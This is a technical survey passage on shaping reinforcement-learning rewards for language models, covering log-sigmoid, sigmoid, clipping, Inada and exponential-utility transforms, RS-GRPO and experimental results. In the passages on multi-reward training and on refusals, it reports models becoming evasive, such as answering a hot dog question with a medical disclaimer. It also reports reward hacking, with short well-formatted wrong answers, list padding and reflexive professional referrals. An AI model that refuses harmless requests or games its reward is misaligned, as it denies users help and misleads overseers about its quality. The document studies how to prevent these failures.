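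For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the base policy's rewards on each prompt. Most base outputs then start on the nearly straight part of the curve, which only begins to limit the gain from higher rewards once the policy has improved. To estimate percentiles for each prompt, they sampled 64 responses per prompt, then trained one model to predict the mean reward and another to predict the standard deviation. They combined the two predictions by assuming a normal distribution, in which, for example, the mean plus 0.7 standard deviations is roughly the 75th percentile.

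For harmlessness, variations of a canned refusal, "I can't answer that", set the zero point, so an output at zero is as harmless as saying nothing useful. At $\gamma=1$, a more harmless output can at most double its odds relative to the refusal. The raw reward has no such limit, so a policy keeps gaining by becoming more cautious.

A simpler reference may be enough. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled up to ten base-policy responses per prompt as references for a plain sigmoid. One response worked about as well as ten. Using no reference worked much worse, which agrees with the ablation by Wang and colleagues.

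### Sigmoids, ceilings and the Inada transform

Fu and colleagues propose the plain sigmoid of the centred reward, $u=\sigma(z)$, averaged over references when they use several. The result is the reward model's estimate of how often the output would beat a base-policy response. They argue that a training reward should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. Policies start near $z=0$, where the sigmoid is steepest.

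The sigmoid's Arrow–Pratt coefficient is $2\sigma(z)-1$, which is negative below the reference, so training is risk seeking among bad outputs. Improving an output from $z=-6$ to $z=-2$ raises the sigmoid by only 0.12, compared with 3.88 for log-sigmoid. If most outputs for a prompt are terrible, the sigmoid adds little reward for improving them to merely bad.

Clipping limits the reward with a piecewise-linear function. A ceiling $\min(r,c)$ is risk neutral below $c$, averse to gambles that straddle it, and indifferent to differences above it. This suits cases where higher reward has no further value past a known point. For example, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) scores helpfulness as $\min(\text{words}/150,\,1)$, a crude proxy that credits a developed answer but gives nothing for further length. A floor gives every output below it the same score,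 so training becomes risk seeking around the floor and stops distinguishing bad outputs from disastrous ones.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues started from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe plausible utility functions. These require that more is always better, that each further unit adds less, that the slope falls to zero at very high levels, and that it becomes infinite as the amount approaches zero. Their Inada reward transform has a threshold $\tau$, a penalty slope $b$ and a curvature $\rho$ (the paper calls the last two β and γ):

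$$u(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\rho}-1}{1-\rho} & r>\tau\\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

When $\rho=1$, the upper branch becomes $\log(r-\tau+1)$. The lower branch is a straight line, so the transform doesn't meet the condition on infinite slope. Its aversion to bad outcomes comes from the kink at the threshold. With $b=2$ and no curvature, a coin flip between one unit above the threshold and one unit below is worth the same as a certain reward 0.25 units below it. Above the threshold, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion is $\rho/(r-\tau+1)$, which shrinks as rewards rise. The logarithm slows gains without capping them. Its slope is still 0.14 at six units above the threshold, while log-sigmoid's slope at $z=6$ is 0.0025.

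The certainty equivalents of two coin flips show how these shapes differ:

| Utility of the centred score z | Arrow–Pratt coefficient | −6 or −2 | 2 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Log-sigmoid | σ(z) | −4.05 | 2.71 |
| Sigmoid | 2σ(z) − 1 | −2.74 | 2.74 |
| Clipped to between −3 and 3 | 0 between the limits | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Inada (τ = 0, b = 2, ρ = 1) | 0 below τ, 1/(z + 1) above | −4 | 3.58 |
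| z − exp(−z) | σ(−z) | −5.32 | 3.95 |

All five transforms create risk aversion on the good gamble, though the last one does so only slightly. Their effects on the bad gamble vary much more. Under the sigmoid and the two-sided clip, the bad gamble is worth well above its mean, so a developer who picks one of them as a "cautious" reward gets caution only among outputs that are already acceptable.

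### Combining rewards as a logical AND

Developers usually want a model to have several properties at once, and they commonly add up the rewards for these properties with fixed weights. A high score on one property can then hide a failure on another. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report this happening in a mathematics run that weighted accuracy, format and length equally. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

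The goal that led to log-sigmoid extends naturally to this problem: condition on the output being good in every respect. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and output, the judgements on different properties are independent. The probabilities then multiply and their logarithms add:

$$u=\log\prod_i\sigma(z_i)=\sum_i\log\sigma(z_i).$$

Suppose one output beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have equal sums, so training on that sum treats them alike. Training on the transformed sum at $\gamma=1$ raises the odds of the balanced output relative to the lopsided one by a factor of $0.81/0.4455\approx1.8$.

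The slope of each term, $1-\sigma(z_i)$, is the probability that the output fails on that property. For the lopsided output, a small improvement in the weak property raises the total reward 55 times as much as the same improvement in the strong one, while for the balanced output the two improvements raise it equally.

The independence assumption can fail. If a prompt is ambiguous and an answer is both helpful and accurate under one reading but neither under the other, the two judgements are correlated. If the readings are equally likely, the answer is good on both counts half the time, but multiplying the two probabilities gives a quarter. Two reward models that measure nearly the same property cause a similar problem, because the sum counts that property twice. Wang and colleagues adjust the references instead of setting explicit weights. A lower reference for one property makes its reward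 saturate sooner, so the optimization focuses more on the others.

Summing transformed rewards does not act as a logical AND when the rewards are 0 or 1. With log-sigmoid, each passed check still adds the same amount to the sum, so a wrong answer that passes its format and length checks gets two thirds of the possible gain. Multiplying the original rewards gives that answer zero, but the signal is sparser because nearly every sample may fail at least one check early in training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues keep the sum but adjust its weights during training, raising them for rewards that are lagging, unstable or stagnant. On three mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% with adaptive weights. Format compliance was lower with adaptive weights, at 70% compared with 94% for fixed weights.

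*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on safety-related prompts with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each from 0 to 1. A response with a serious safety violation gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is.

Multiplying the scores requires each output to be both helpful and safe, but it doesn't create risk aversion across outputs. If half of a policy's responses are perfect and score 1, and half are serious violations and score 0, its average reward is 0.5. A policy that always refuses politely, with a helpfulness of 0.4 and perfect safety, averages 0.4. Taking the logarithm of the product before averaging would reverse that order, because a single zero makes the average minus infinity. A KL penalty still lowers the probability of violations under either version, but they remain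 more likely with the plain product.

### Evidence from 2024 and a later test

Wang and colleagues tested log-sigmoid on PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, using Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 220-million-parameter reward models on half of the data and used the other half for reinforcement learning with PPO, a policy-gradient method in which a second network, the critic, predicts future reward. For each reward type, they trained eight policies for helpfulness and six for harmlessness, each with a different $\gamma$, and compared the resulting curves of win rate against KL.

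Two automated judges scored the results. One was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, which counted an output as a win only if it beat the 85th percentile of base responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a PaLM 2 model that compared pairs of responses, with the order swapped to cancel position bias. Under both judges, log-sigmoid beat the raw reward at every KL level.

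The policies also took fewer shortcuts. Training on the raw helpfulness reward produced many answers formatted as lists, and training on the raw harmlessness reward produced many that told the user to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both kinds of answer were much less common with log-sigmoid. This evidence depends less on a judge's taste, since simple text searches can count lists and mentions of professions.

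For the combined objective, an output won if it beat the base median on both properties. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weights. The transformed sum did better than this baseline at low KL, where policies have had little opportunity to exploit the reward model, and much better at high KL. It also did better in best-of-N sampling with up to 191 samples. An increasing transform of a single reward can't change which sample scores highest, so the best-of-N improvement must come from how the transform changes the way the two rewards combine.

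These are 2024 results on a small model, and a direct later test was less favourable. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preference data, and compared log-sigmoid with several alternatives. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the responses against those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below come from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for response length:

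| Training reward | Win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 2008 |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 3096 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 3183 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1159 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6 | 1556 |
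| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 1207 |

Training with log-sigmoid avoided the collapse seen with the raw reward, but the resulting model ended slightly below the starting model. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, it scored 4.82 out of 10, above the starting model's 4.56. Training with the sigmoid gave a score of 5.06, and training with the raw reward gave 1.93.

The table does not show how much of this is due to curvature, because every run used the same small KL coefficient, 0.005, and so the runs were not matched on KL. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is linear at any given moment, yet its results came close to the sigmoid's. It squeezes the rewards into a narrow range, which makes a fixed KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with the raw reward. Much of the sigmoid's advantage over the raw reward could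 therefore come from weaker optimization pressure.

The comparison between sigmoid and log-sigmoid has the same problem. With the same reference, the two curves have almost identical slopes at high scores, so they should discourage extreme scores about equally. But Fu and colleagues gave log-sigmoid a higher reference, so it levelled off at higher scores. Log-sigmoid is also twice as steep as the sigmoid at the reference and more than twice as steep below it. A larger $\gamma$ or a lower reference might have closed the gap.

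Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the policy's running mean, so the ceiling rose as scores rose. When Fu and colleagues used a fixed ceiling instead, lower ceilings reduced reward hacking.

They also suggest that the sigmoid succeeds because bounded rewards are easier for the critic to predict. Log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so it lacks this advantage. Their later runs on Anthropic's helpfulness data fit this explanation. With PPO, raw-reward training collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while the sigmoid runs stayed stable. With GRPO, which has no critic, the sigmoid helped less. On Llama3.1-8B, its final win rate was near 62%, against 52% for the raw reward. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, 84% to 81%.

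GPT-5-nano judged those later runs. To check its judgments, two of the paper's authors labelled 200 comparisons involving a sigmoid-trained policy. One preferred the policy 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, and each agreed with the judge on about three quarters of the individual comparisons. This supports the judge's results for that one policy but doesn't test its comparison between transforms.

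Both papers support flattening the reward at high scores, where reward models are least reliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win probability tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8 but tracked it poorly above that. On a centred Bradley–Terry scale, 0.8 corresponds to $z\approx1.4$, so it is reasonable for the curve to have started flattening by that point.

### The Inada experiments

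Maura-Rivero and colleagues used Gemma 2B for the policy and both reward models, and trained on the same Anthropic data. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, then added the raw helpfulness reward. For comparison, they trained a policy on the sum of the two raw rewards. All runs used a KL coefficient of 0.2. They chose a threshold of 0, a penalty slope of 2 and a curvature of 1 by grid search on validation data.

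A larger language model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the outputs. Excluding ties, the transformed policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the policy won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%. If ties count as half a win, its win rate is 61% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues presented the same figures at a workshop in May 2026.

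The ablations changed one setting at a time:

| Penalty slope b | Curvature ρ | Harmlessness wins (%) | Helpfulness wins (%) | Harmlessness ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75 | 52 | 55 |
| 1 | 1 | 88 | 7 | 82 |
| 2 | 0 | 65 | 60 | 52 |

Without the extra penalty slope, the policy dodged questions, and the judge rarely rated its answers harmful but almost never rated them helpful. Removing the curvature had a much smaller effect, making the policy somewhat less harmless but more helpful. The penalty slope therefore seems more important than the diminishing returns that motivated the method.

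It isn't clear why a weaker penalty on harmful outputs would make a policy more evasive, and other results in the grid are just as hard to explain. Increasing the slope from 2 to 3, with no curvature, reduced harmlessness wins from 65% to 25%. The grid also includes an unintended test for noise, because with a slope of 1 and no curvature the transform is $r-\tau$, and subtracting a constant cannot change the optimum. Yet policies trained with thresholds of −10, −1 and 5 scored between 49% and 55% on harmlessness and between 51% and 63% on helpfulness, counting ties as half.

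Chance may explain part of this spread, and the critic may have handled the shifted rewards poorly. The selected policy's 61% on harmlessness is above the range, so that gain may well be real, but its 52% on helpfulness is within the range. A penalty slope of 2 also gives harmlessness more weight in the sum, and the comparison lacks a baseline that makes only that change.

Using a single threshold for all prompts is also questionable. Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across prompts, so a fixed threshold can be arbitrarily strict on one prompt and lenient on another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues nevertheless consider it more principled and scalable than a separate reference for each prompt.

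### Refusing as the safe choice

Risk aversion makes refusals more attractive, because a refusal has a predictable score. Suppose a refusal is the reference, with $z=0$, an attempted answer scores 3 if it goes well and −6 if it goes badly, and the policy can't tell in advance which attempts will go badly. Under the raw reward, refusing is better once more than 33% of attempts go badly. The threshold falls to 11% under log-sigmoid and to 10% under the Inada transform with the selected settings. The sigmoid raises it to 48%, so it favours attempting more than the raw reward does.

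Whether 11% is too cautious depends on the stakes. It may be sensible for questions about drug doses but absurd for questions about hot dog toppings. Maura-Rivero and colleagues include a question about hot dog toppings among their sample prompts, and the policy trained on the plain sum answered it with pleasantries and a medical disclaimer. So a strong enough harmlessness reward can cause evasiveness even without a concave transform.

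A developer who looks only at harmlessness will miss this drawback, because the evasive policy had the highest harmlessness win rate of the three in the ablation above. Combining the rewards as an AND helps in principle, since an empty refusal fails on helpfulness. How much it helps depends on the helpfulness score a refusal receives.

Under the OpenAI reward, a response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful instead, such as safe general information or a clear explanation of why the model can't say more. The model can therefore still earn reward by writing a better refusal when a full answer would violate the policy.

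Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues compared this approach with refusal training in two otherwise similar models, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They report that it substantially increased helpfulness, kept safety about the same on clearly malicious prompts, and made responses safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses ("dual-use" prompts), such as a question about igniting fireworks from a distance. A reasoning model graded the responses, and human reviewers provided a further check. The two models also differed in their supervised training examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the rewards.

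## Setting the risk level with one number: exponential utility

The log-sigmoid and its relatives are more risk averse at some scores than at others, so a developer has to choose where the curve bends. Exponential utility has the same Arrow–Pratt coefficient at every score:

$$u(r)=\frac{e^{\beta r}-1}{\beta},\qquad A(r)=-\beta.$$

The risk parameter $\beta$ therefore sets the risk attitude at every reward level. Positive values make training risk seeking, negative values make it risk averse, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, $u(r)$ approaches the raw reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) extends this idea to problems with many steps and cites work on it by Howard and Matheson from 1972.

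### The entropic certainty equivalent

Solving $u(c)=\mathbb{E}\,u(r)$ for $c$ gives the entropic certainty equivalent:

$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\beta r}.$$

A lottery that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability has a mean of 0.5. Its certainty equivalent is 0.83 at $\beta=4$, 0.62 at $\beta=1$, 0.38 at $\beta=-1$ and 0.17 at $\beta=-4$. As $\beta$ grows, the highest reward dominates the average of the exponentials, so the certainty equivalent approaches the maximum reward. As $\beta$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum.

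As $\beta$ increases, the certainty equivalent approaches the maximum more slowly when the best outcome is rarer. If the best outcome has probability $q$, the certainty equivalent is at most $\log(1/q)/\beta$ below the maximum. This gap is small for a fair lottery at $\beta=4$. But an answer that earns 1 once in a thousand samples, and 0 otherwise, has a certainty equivalent of only 0.013 at $\beta=4$ and 0.17 at $\beta=8$.

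For small $\beta$, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, give the expansion

$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta\approx\text{mean}+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\times\text{variance}.$$

For the fair lottery at $\beta=1$, this approximation gives 0.625, close to the exact 0.620. At $\beta=4$ it gives 1, the maximum possible reward, so it is no longer accurate.

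The parameter's sign can cause confusion when formulas come from other fields. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) applies the same expression, under the name "entropic risk measure", to a loss rather than a reward. High losses are bad, so a positive parameter in that paper emphasizes the worst cases.

With exponential utility, adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent, so unlike log-sigmoid, exponential utility needs no reference score to cancel each prompt's offset. The scale of the rewards does matter, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the objective as risk sensitive as multiplying $\beta$ by ten would.

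### What the logarithm changes

On a single prompt, $\frac1\beta\mathbb{E}\,e^{\beta r}$ and $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\beta r}$ rank all policies identically, because the logarithm is increasing. But training averages over many prompts, and the logarithm then matters because it divides each prompt's gradient by that prompt's own $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\beta r}$.

If the reward model's offset is 5 points higher on one prompt than on an otherwise identical prompt, the first prompt's gradient is $e^5\approx148$ times as large at $\beta=1$ without the logarithm. Taking the logarithm makes the two gradients equal.

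For verifier rewards, the logarithm is responsible for the entire effect. If a policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\beta r}=1+p\,(e^\beta-1),$$

which is a straight line in $p$. Training on it without the logarithm is ordinary training with a different learning rate, as with any other transform of a 0/1 reward. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $p$ gives the prompt weight

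$$w_\beta(p)=\frac{e^\beta-1}{\beta\,\big(1+p\,(e^\beta-1)\big)}.$$

When $\beta$ is positive, this weight falls as $p$ rises. At $\beta=2$, it is 1.95 for a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.47 for one with a 90% success rate.

Sun and colleagues show that as $\beta$ grows, the gradient multiplied by $\beta$ approaches the gradient of the average $\log p$, which weights each prompt by $1/p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this limit as an objective in its own right, called MaxRL. In code, MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each sample's reward and then divides by the mean. With verifier rewards, a positive $\beta$ therefore sets the prompt weights between equal weights and weights of $1/p$.

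### The risk attitude inside the KL penalty

The entropic certainty equivalent also describes training that uses the raw reward and no transform. The earlier derivation of the optimal policy rearranged the KL-regularized objective into $\gamma\log Z-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. At the optimum the second term is zero, so for the raw reward

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,r-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big\}=\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\,e^{r/\gamma}.$$

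The right-hand side is the entropic certainty equivalent of the base policy's lottery, with $\beta=1/\gamma$. A risk-neutral objective with a KL penalty therefore gives the base policy a risk-seeking valuation.

The three outputs used earlier, with rewards −2, 1 and 3, have a mean reward of −0.30 under the base policy. At $\gamma=1$ the best achievable value is 1.15, which is a mean reward of 2.206 minus a KL penalty of 1.054. A second base policy that always earned exactly 1 would have a value of 1, because training would have no better output to select. The first base policy is therefore the better starting point, even though its mean reward is far lower. At $\gamma=10$ training can hardly move the policy away from the base, and the first base policy has a value of −0.14, not far above its mean reward.

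Among policies at the same distance from the base, the one with the highest mean reward still scores highest on the objective, so the identity doesn't imply that the trained policy will gamble. Variation in the base policy is valuable because training can move probability towards the good outputs.

Noorani and colleagues state the identity for both signs of $\beta$. For a negative value, the maximum becomes a minimum over alternative distributions $\rho$:

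$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta(\pi)=\min_\rho\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\rho\,r+\frac{1}{|\beta|}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\Big\}.$$

When $\beta$ is negative, the certainty equivalent values a policy as if an adversary could make its bad outputs more likely but was penalized for every departure from the policy's own probabilities. With a positive $\beta$, maximizing the certainty equivalent means looking for the policy from which another round of KL-regularized training, with $\gamma=1/\beta$, could reach the highest value.

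### The RS-GRPO advantage

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, turns the entropic certainty equivalent into a training method called RS-GRPO. Differentiating the certainty equivalent for one prompt gives

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CE}_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{\beta r}}.$$

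The factor that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the advantage. Subtracting the constant baseline $1/\beta$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged and gives

$$A_\beta(y)=\frac1\beta\left(\frac{e^{\beta r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{\beta r}}-1\right).$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this expression becomes the usual reward minus the mean reward. In practice, the trainer replaces the expectation with an average over the group of samples for the prompt, so only the advantage calculation changes.

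With graded rewards, $\beta$ can change which samples training discourages. Suppose four samples earn 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the mean reward gives them advantages of −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. At $\beta=4$ the advantages are −0.24, −0.15, −0.15 and 0.53, so training discourages the two middle samples about 60% as strongly as the worst one.

With 0/1 rewards, $\beta$ only changes the size of a group's advantages. If four samples earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, centring gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, while $\beta=2$ gives 0.92 and −0.31, each 1.23 times as large. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds exactly for every group, with the multiplier $w_\beta(\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of the group that succeeded.

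Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the multiplier and with it any effect of $\beta$, but RS-GRPO leaves that division out. Within a prompt, a rare correct solution gets the same advantage as a common one, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The group average also introduces an error. Yu and colleagues point out that putting an observed success fraction into a non-linear formula doesn't guarantee an unbiased gradient. The problem is worst for rare successes. If the policy solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts, 98% of groups of 16 contain no success, and their advantages are zero at any $\beta$.

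### Why larger values first help and then slow learning

Jiang and colleagues motivate risk seeking with a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly picks one of 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The rewards form a high peak at 1.0 and a lower one at 0.6. The initial policy puts most of its probability near the lower peak, much as a pretrained model might favour a decent but imperfect approach. Training stayed at the lower peak when $\beta$ was below 4 and reached the higher one when $\beta$ was 4 or more.

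A smaller example shows how ordinary training gets stuck. Suppose three actions earn 0, 0.6 and 1, with initial probabilities of 5%, 94% and 1%. The mean reward is 0.574, so the middle action has a slightly positive advantage. The policy samples it so often that its many small updates outweigh the rare large updates for the best action, so a small gradient step makes the best action less likely. The same happens at $\beta=2$, but at $\beta=4$ the middle action's advantage is almost zero and the best action gains probability.

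Jiang and colleagues prove that such starting points exist whenever some action's reward lies strictly between the worst and the best. They also prove that a large enough $\beta$ always raises the probability of the best action in the next step. Their proof uses the threshold

$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{\Delta}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best})},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Above it, every action except the best has a negative advantage. In the three-action example the threshold is 11.5, although 4 was already enough. So the guarantee is conservative, but it shows that smaller reward gaps and rarer solutions call for a larger $\beta$.

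Another of their lemmas shows why $\beta$ shouldn't simply be as large as possible. Once $\beta$ is large, the best action's advantage is approximately

$$\frac1\beta\left(\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best})}-1\right),$$

which shrinks as $\beta$ grows. Each step still helps, but by less. In the bandit experiment, convergence slowed accordingly.

This slowdown comes from the factor $1/\beta$, so a higher learning rate could offset it. MaxRL's advantages don't contain that factor. Optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, which also largely cancels any factor common to all prompts. The lemma is therefore a weaker argument against a large $\beta$ in language-model training than in the bandit.

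The argument for risk seeking also applies only partly when rewards are 0 or 1. No answer earns an intermediate reward, so the trap in the bandit example cannot arise within a prompt. Any benefit on mathematics must come from giving harder prompts more influence over the parameters that all prompts share.

### Results on mathematics

Jiang and colleagues trained five models on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards, 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The GRPO baseline used the same settings with ordinary centred rewards. The table shows the runs at $\beta=2$ for three of the models, averaged over six benchmarks, in per cent:

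| Model and training set | GRPO pass@1 | RS-GRPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@32 | RS-GRPO pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath-103K | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath-103K | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17K | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-12K | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-12K | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

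RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 1.6 to 5 points, while pass@1 stayed about the same or rose by up to 2.6 points. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so a one-point difference in pass@1 is weak evidence. The gains in pass@32 are larger and appear in every run.

Methods designed for pass@k sometimes beat RS-GRPO on pass@k. On the 7B model with DeepMath-103K, a method by Mahdavi and colleagues reached a pass@32 of 51.0%, compared with 48.3% for RS-GRPO, but its pass@1 was 2.4 points lower. Jiang and colleagues attribute their method's higher pass@1 to the training signal it keeps on easy prompts. At $\beta=2$ the prompt weight never falls below 0.43, whereas with several pass@k methods the policy stops learning from a prompt once it solves that prompt often enough.

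Success rates on individual problems show the trade-off. After RS-GRPO, 8% of problems that the GRPO model never solved had success rates of up to 40%, while 3% fell from that range to zero. But success rates dropped on 3% of the problems that the GRPO model always solved, and only 1% improved to a perfect success rate.

RS-GRPO didn't always improve on the base model. When Jiang and colleagues drew hundreds of samples per problem, RS-GRPO trained with $\beta=8$ beat three of the five base models, but not Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Llama, pass@32 on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 89.6% before training to 78.4% after GRPO. With RS-GRPO at $\beta=2$, it fell about half as far, to 83.8%.

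The ablation compared $\beta$ values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models. With larger values, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. Risk seeking raised pass@32 by about 5 points, and $\beta=2$ gave the best balance, with a gain of 1 to 2 points in pass@1 on the 7B model. Jiang and colleagues judged this balance on the same benchmarks they used to report results, so the results for $\beta=2$ may look slightly better than they should.

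A constant $\beta$ of 2 did at least as well on pass@1 as three alternatives: starting with a high $\beta$ and lowering it gradually, switching to ordinary training partway through, and using a larger $\beta$ for harder prompts.

### Follow-ups and objections in 2026

Yu and colleagues tested the same advantage on diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in several words at a time. They used a larger $\beta$ while most of the current block was still masked and halved it as the text appeared. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this scored 8.9 and 10.0 points higher than centred GRPO in pass@64 on two sets of competition problems, and 1.2 and 1.9 points higher in pass@1.

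Most of that gain doesn't need the schedule. A constant $\beta$ of 1.5 came within 0.5 points of the schedule's result at pass@1 and 2.3 points at pass@64. The gain doesn't come from larger updates either. When Yu and colleagues rescaled the advantages to match GRPO's overall magnitude, pass@1 changed by at most 0.24 points. However, they used the evaluation results to select checkpoints and schedules, and they repeated only the sampling, not the training.

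MaxRL, which corresponds to the large-$\beta$ limit, outperformed GRPO in tests by Sun and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Averaged over five benchmarks, MaxRL reached a pass@1 of 16.9% and a pass@64 of 37.7%, compared with 16.1% and 32.6% for GRPO. These results support giving hard prompts more weight, although GRPO's weights also rise for very easy prompts, so the comparison isn't with equal weighting.

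Sun and colleagues object to weighting prompts only by success rate. Early in training, most success rates are near zero, so prompts the model could soon learn get almost the same weight as prompts out of reach. Their rank-based method, CurveRL, scored 17.1% and 39.9% in the same test. They didn't test RS-GRPO at a moderate $\beta$, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain against a well-tuned RS-GRPO. They also argue that no risk level is best for every purpose.

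### Choosing the sign and size of β

The sign of $\beta$ should depend on how people will use the outputs. A positive $\beta$ suits tasks where someone can generate many attempts and reliably pick out a good one, such as writing a program that has a thorough test suite. It is a poor choice when the reward model is unreliable, because the highest scores may be errors.

A negative $\beta$ suits a system that shows its user a single answer, when a bad answer does far more harm than a good one does good. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* gives medical and legal advice as examples, and warns that the same caution could make casual conversation or creative writing less helpful and less varied. With 0/1 rewards, a negative $\beta$ also gives more weight to prompts that the policy already solves. When $\beta=-2$, the weight is 1.95 at a 90% success rate and 0.47 at 10%. This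 weighting helps only if the aim is near-perfect reliability on the prompts it favors.

For 0/1 rewards, $\beta=2$ is a reasonable first value. With groups of 16 samples, it gives a group with one success 5 times the weight of a group with 15 successes. This ratio rises to 11.8 at $\beta=4$ and 14.9 at $\beta=8$, and it cannot exceed 15, so raising $\beta$ beyond about 8 changes little except the overall size of the update.

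Yu and colleagues suggest starting from $\beta=-\log(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the initial policy's average success rate. For their 4-billion-parameter model, $\bar p$ was about 0.66, which gives $\beta=1.08$. The resulting schedule came within 0.47 points of the selected one at pass@1. But for a model with a 10% success rate, the rule gives only 0.11, which is almost risk neutral, even though such a model has the most hard prompts to learn from. Yu and colleagues offer the rule as a starting point for a search, and one good match is weak evidence for using it as more than that.

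For graded rewards, the effect of $\beta$ depends on its product with the standard deviation of the rewards on a typical prompt. If the rewards are roughly normal, a product of 1 moves the certainty equivalent half a standard deviation away from the mean. The exponential weights then give a large group an effective sample size of about 37% of its actual size, or about 6 out of 16. At a product of 2, one or two samples usually carry most of the weight. So if a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 3, a first value of $\beta$ to try might be 0.3 or −0.3. Copying $\beta=2$ from the mathematics experiments would give a product of 6, and training would in effect keep only the top-scoring sample. If the pipeline standardizes rewards before applying the exponential, $\beta$ refers to the standardized scale.

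A standard deviation describes rare disasters poorly, so they need separate attention. Suppose a policy earns 1 on 99% of its outputs and −10 on the rest, for a mean of 0.89. Its certainty equivalent is 0.80 at $\beta=-0.1$ and −5.4 at $\beta=-1$, so with a tenfold change in $\beta$, the disaster goes from having a small effect on the objective to almost entirely determining it. A group of 16 samples contains no disaster 85% of the time, and in those groups every advantage is zero, whatever $\beta$ is.

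## Training for the worst outputs: methods from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

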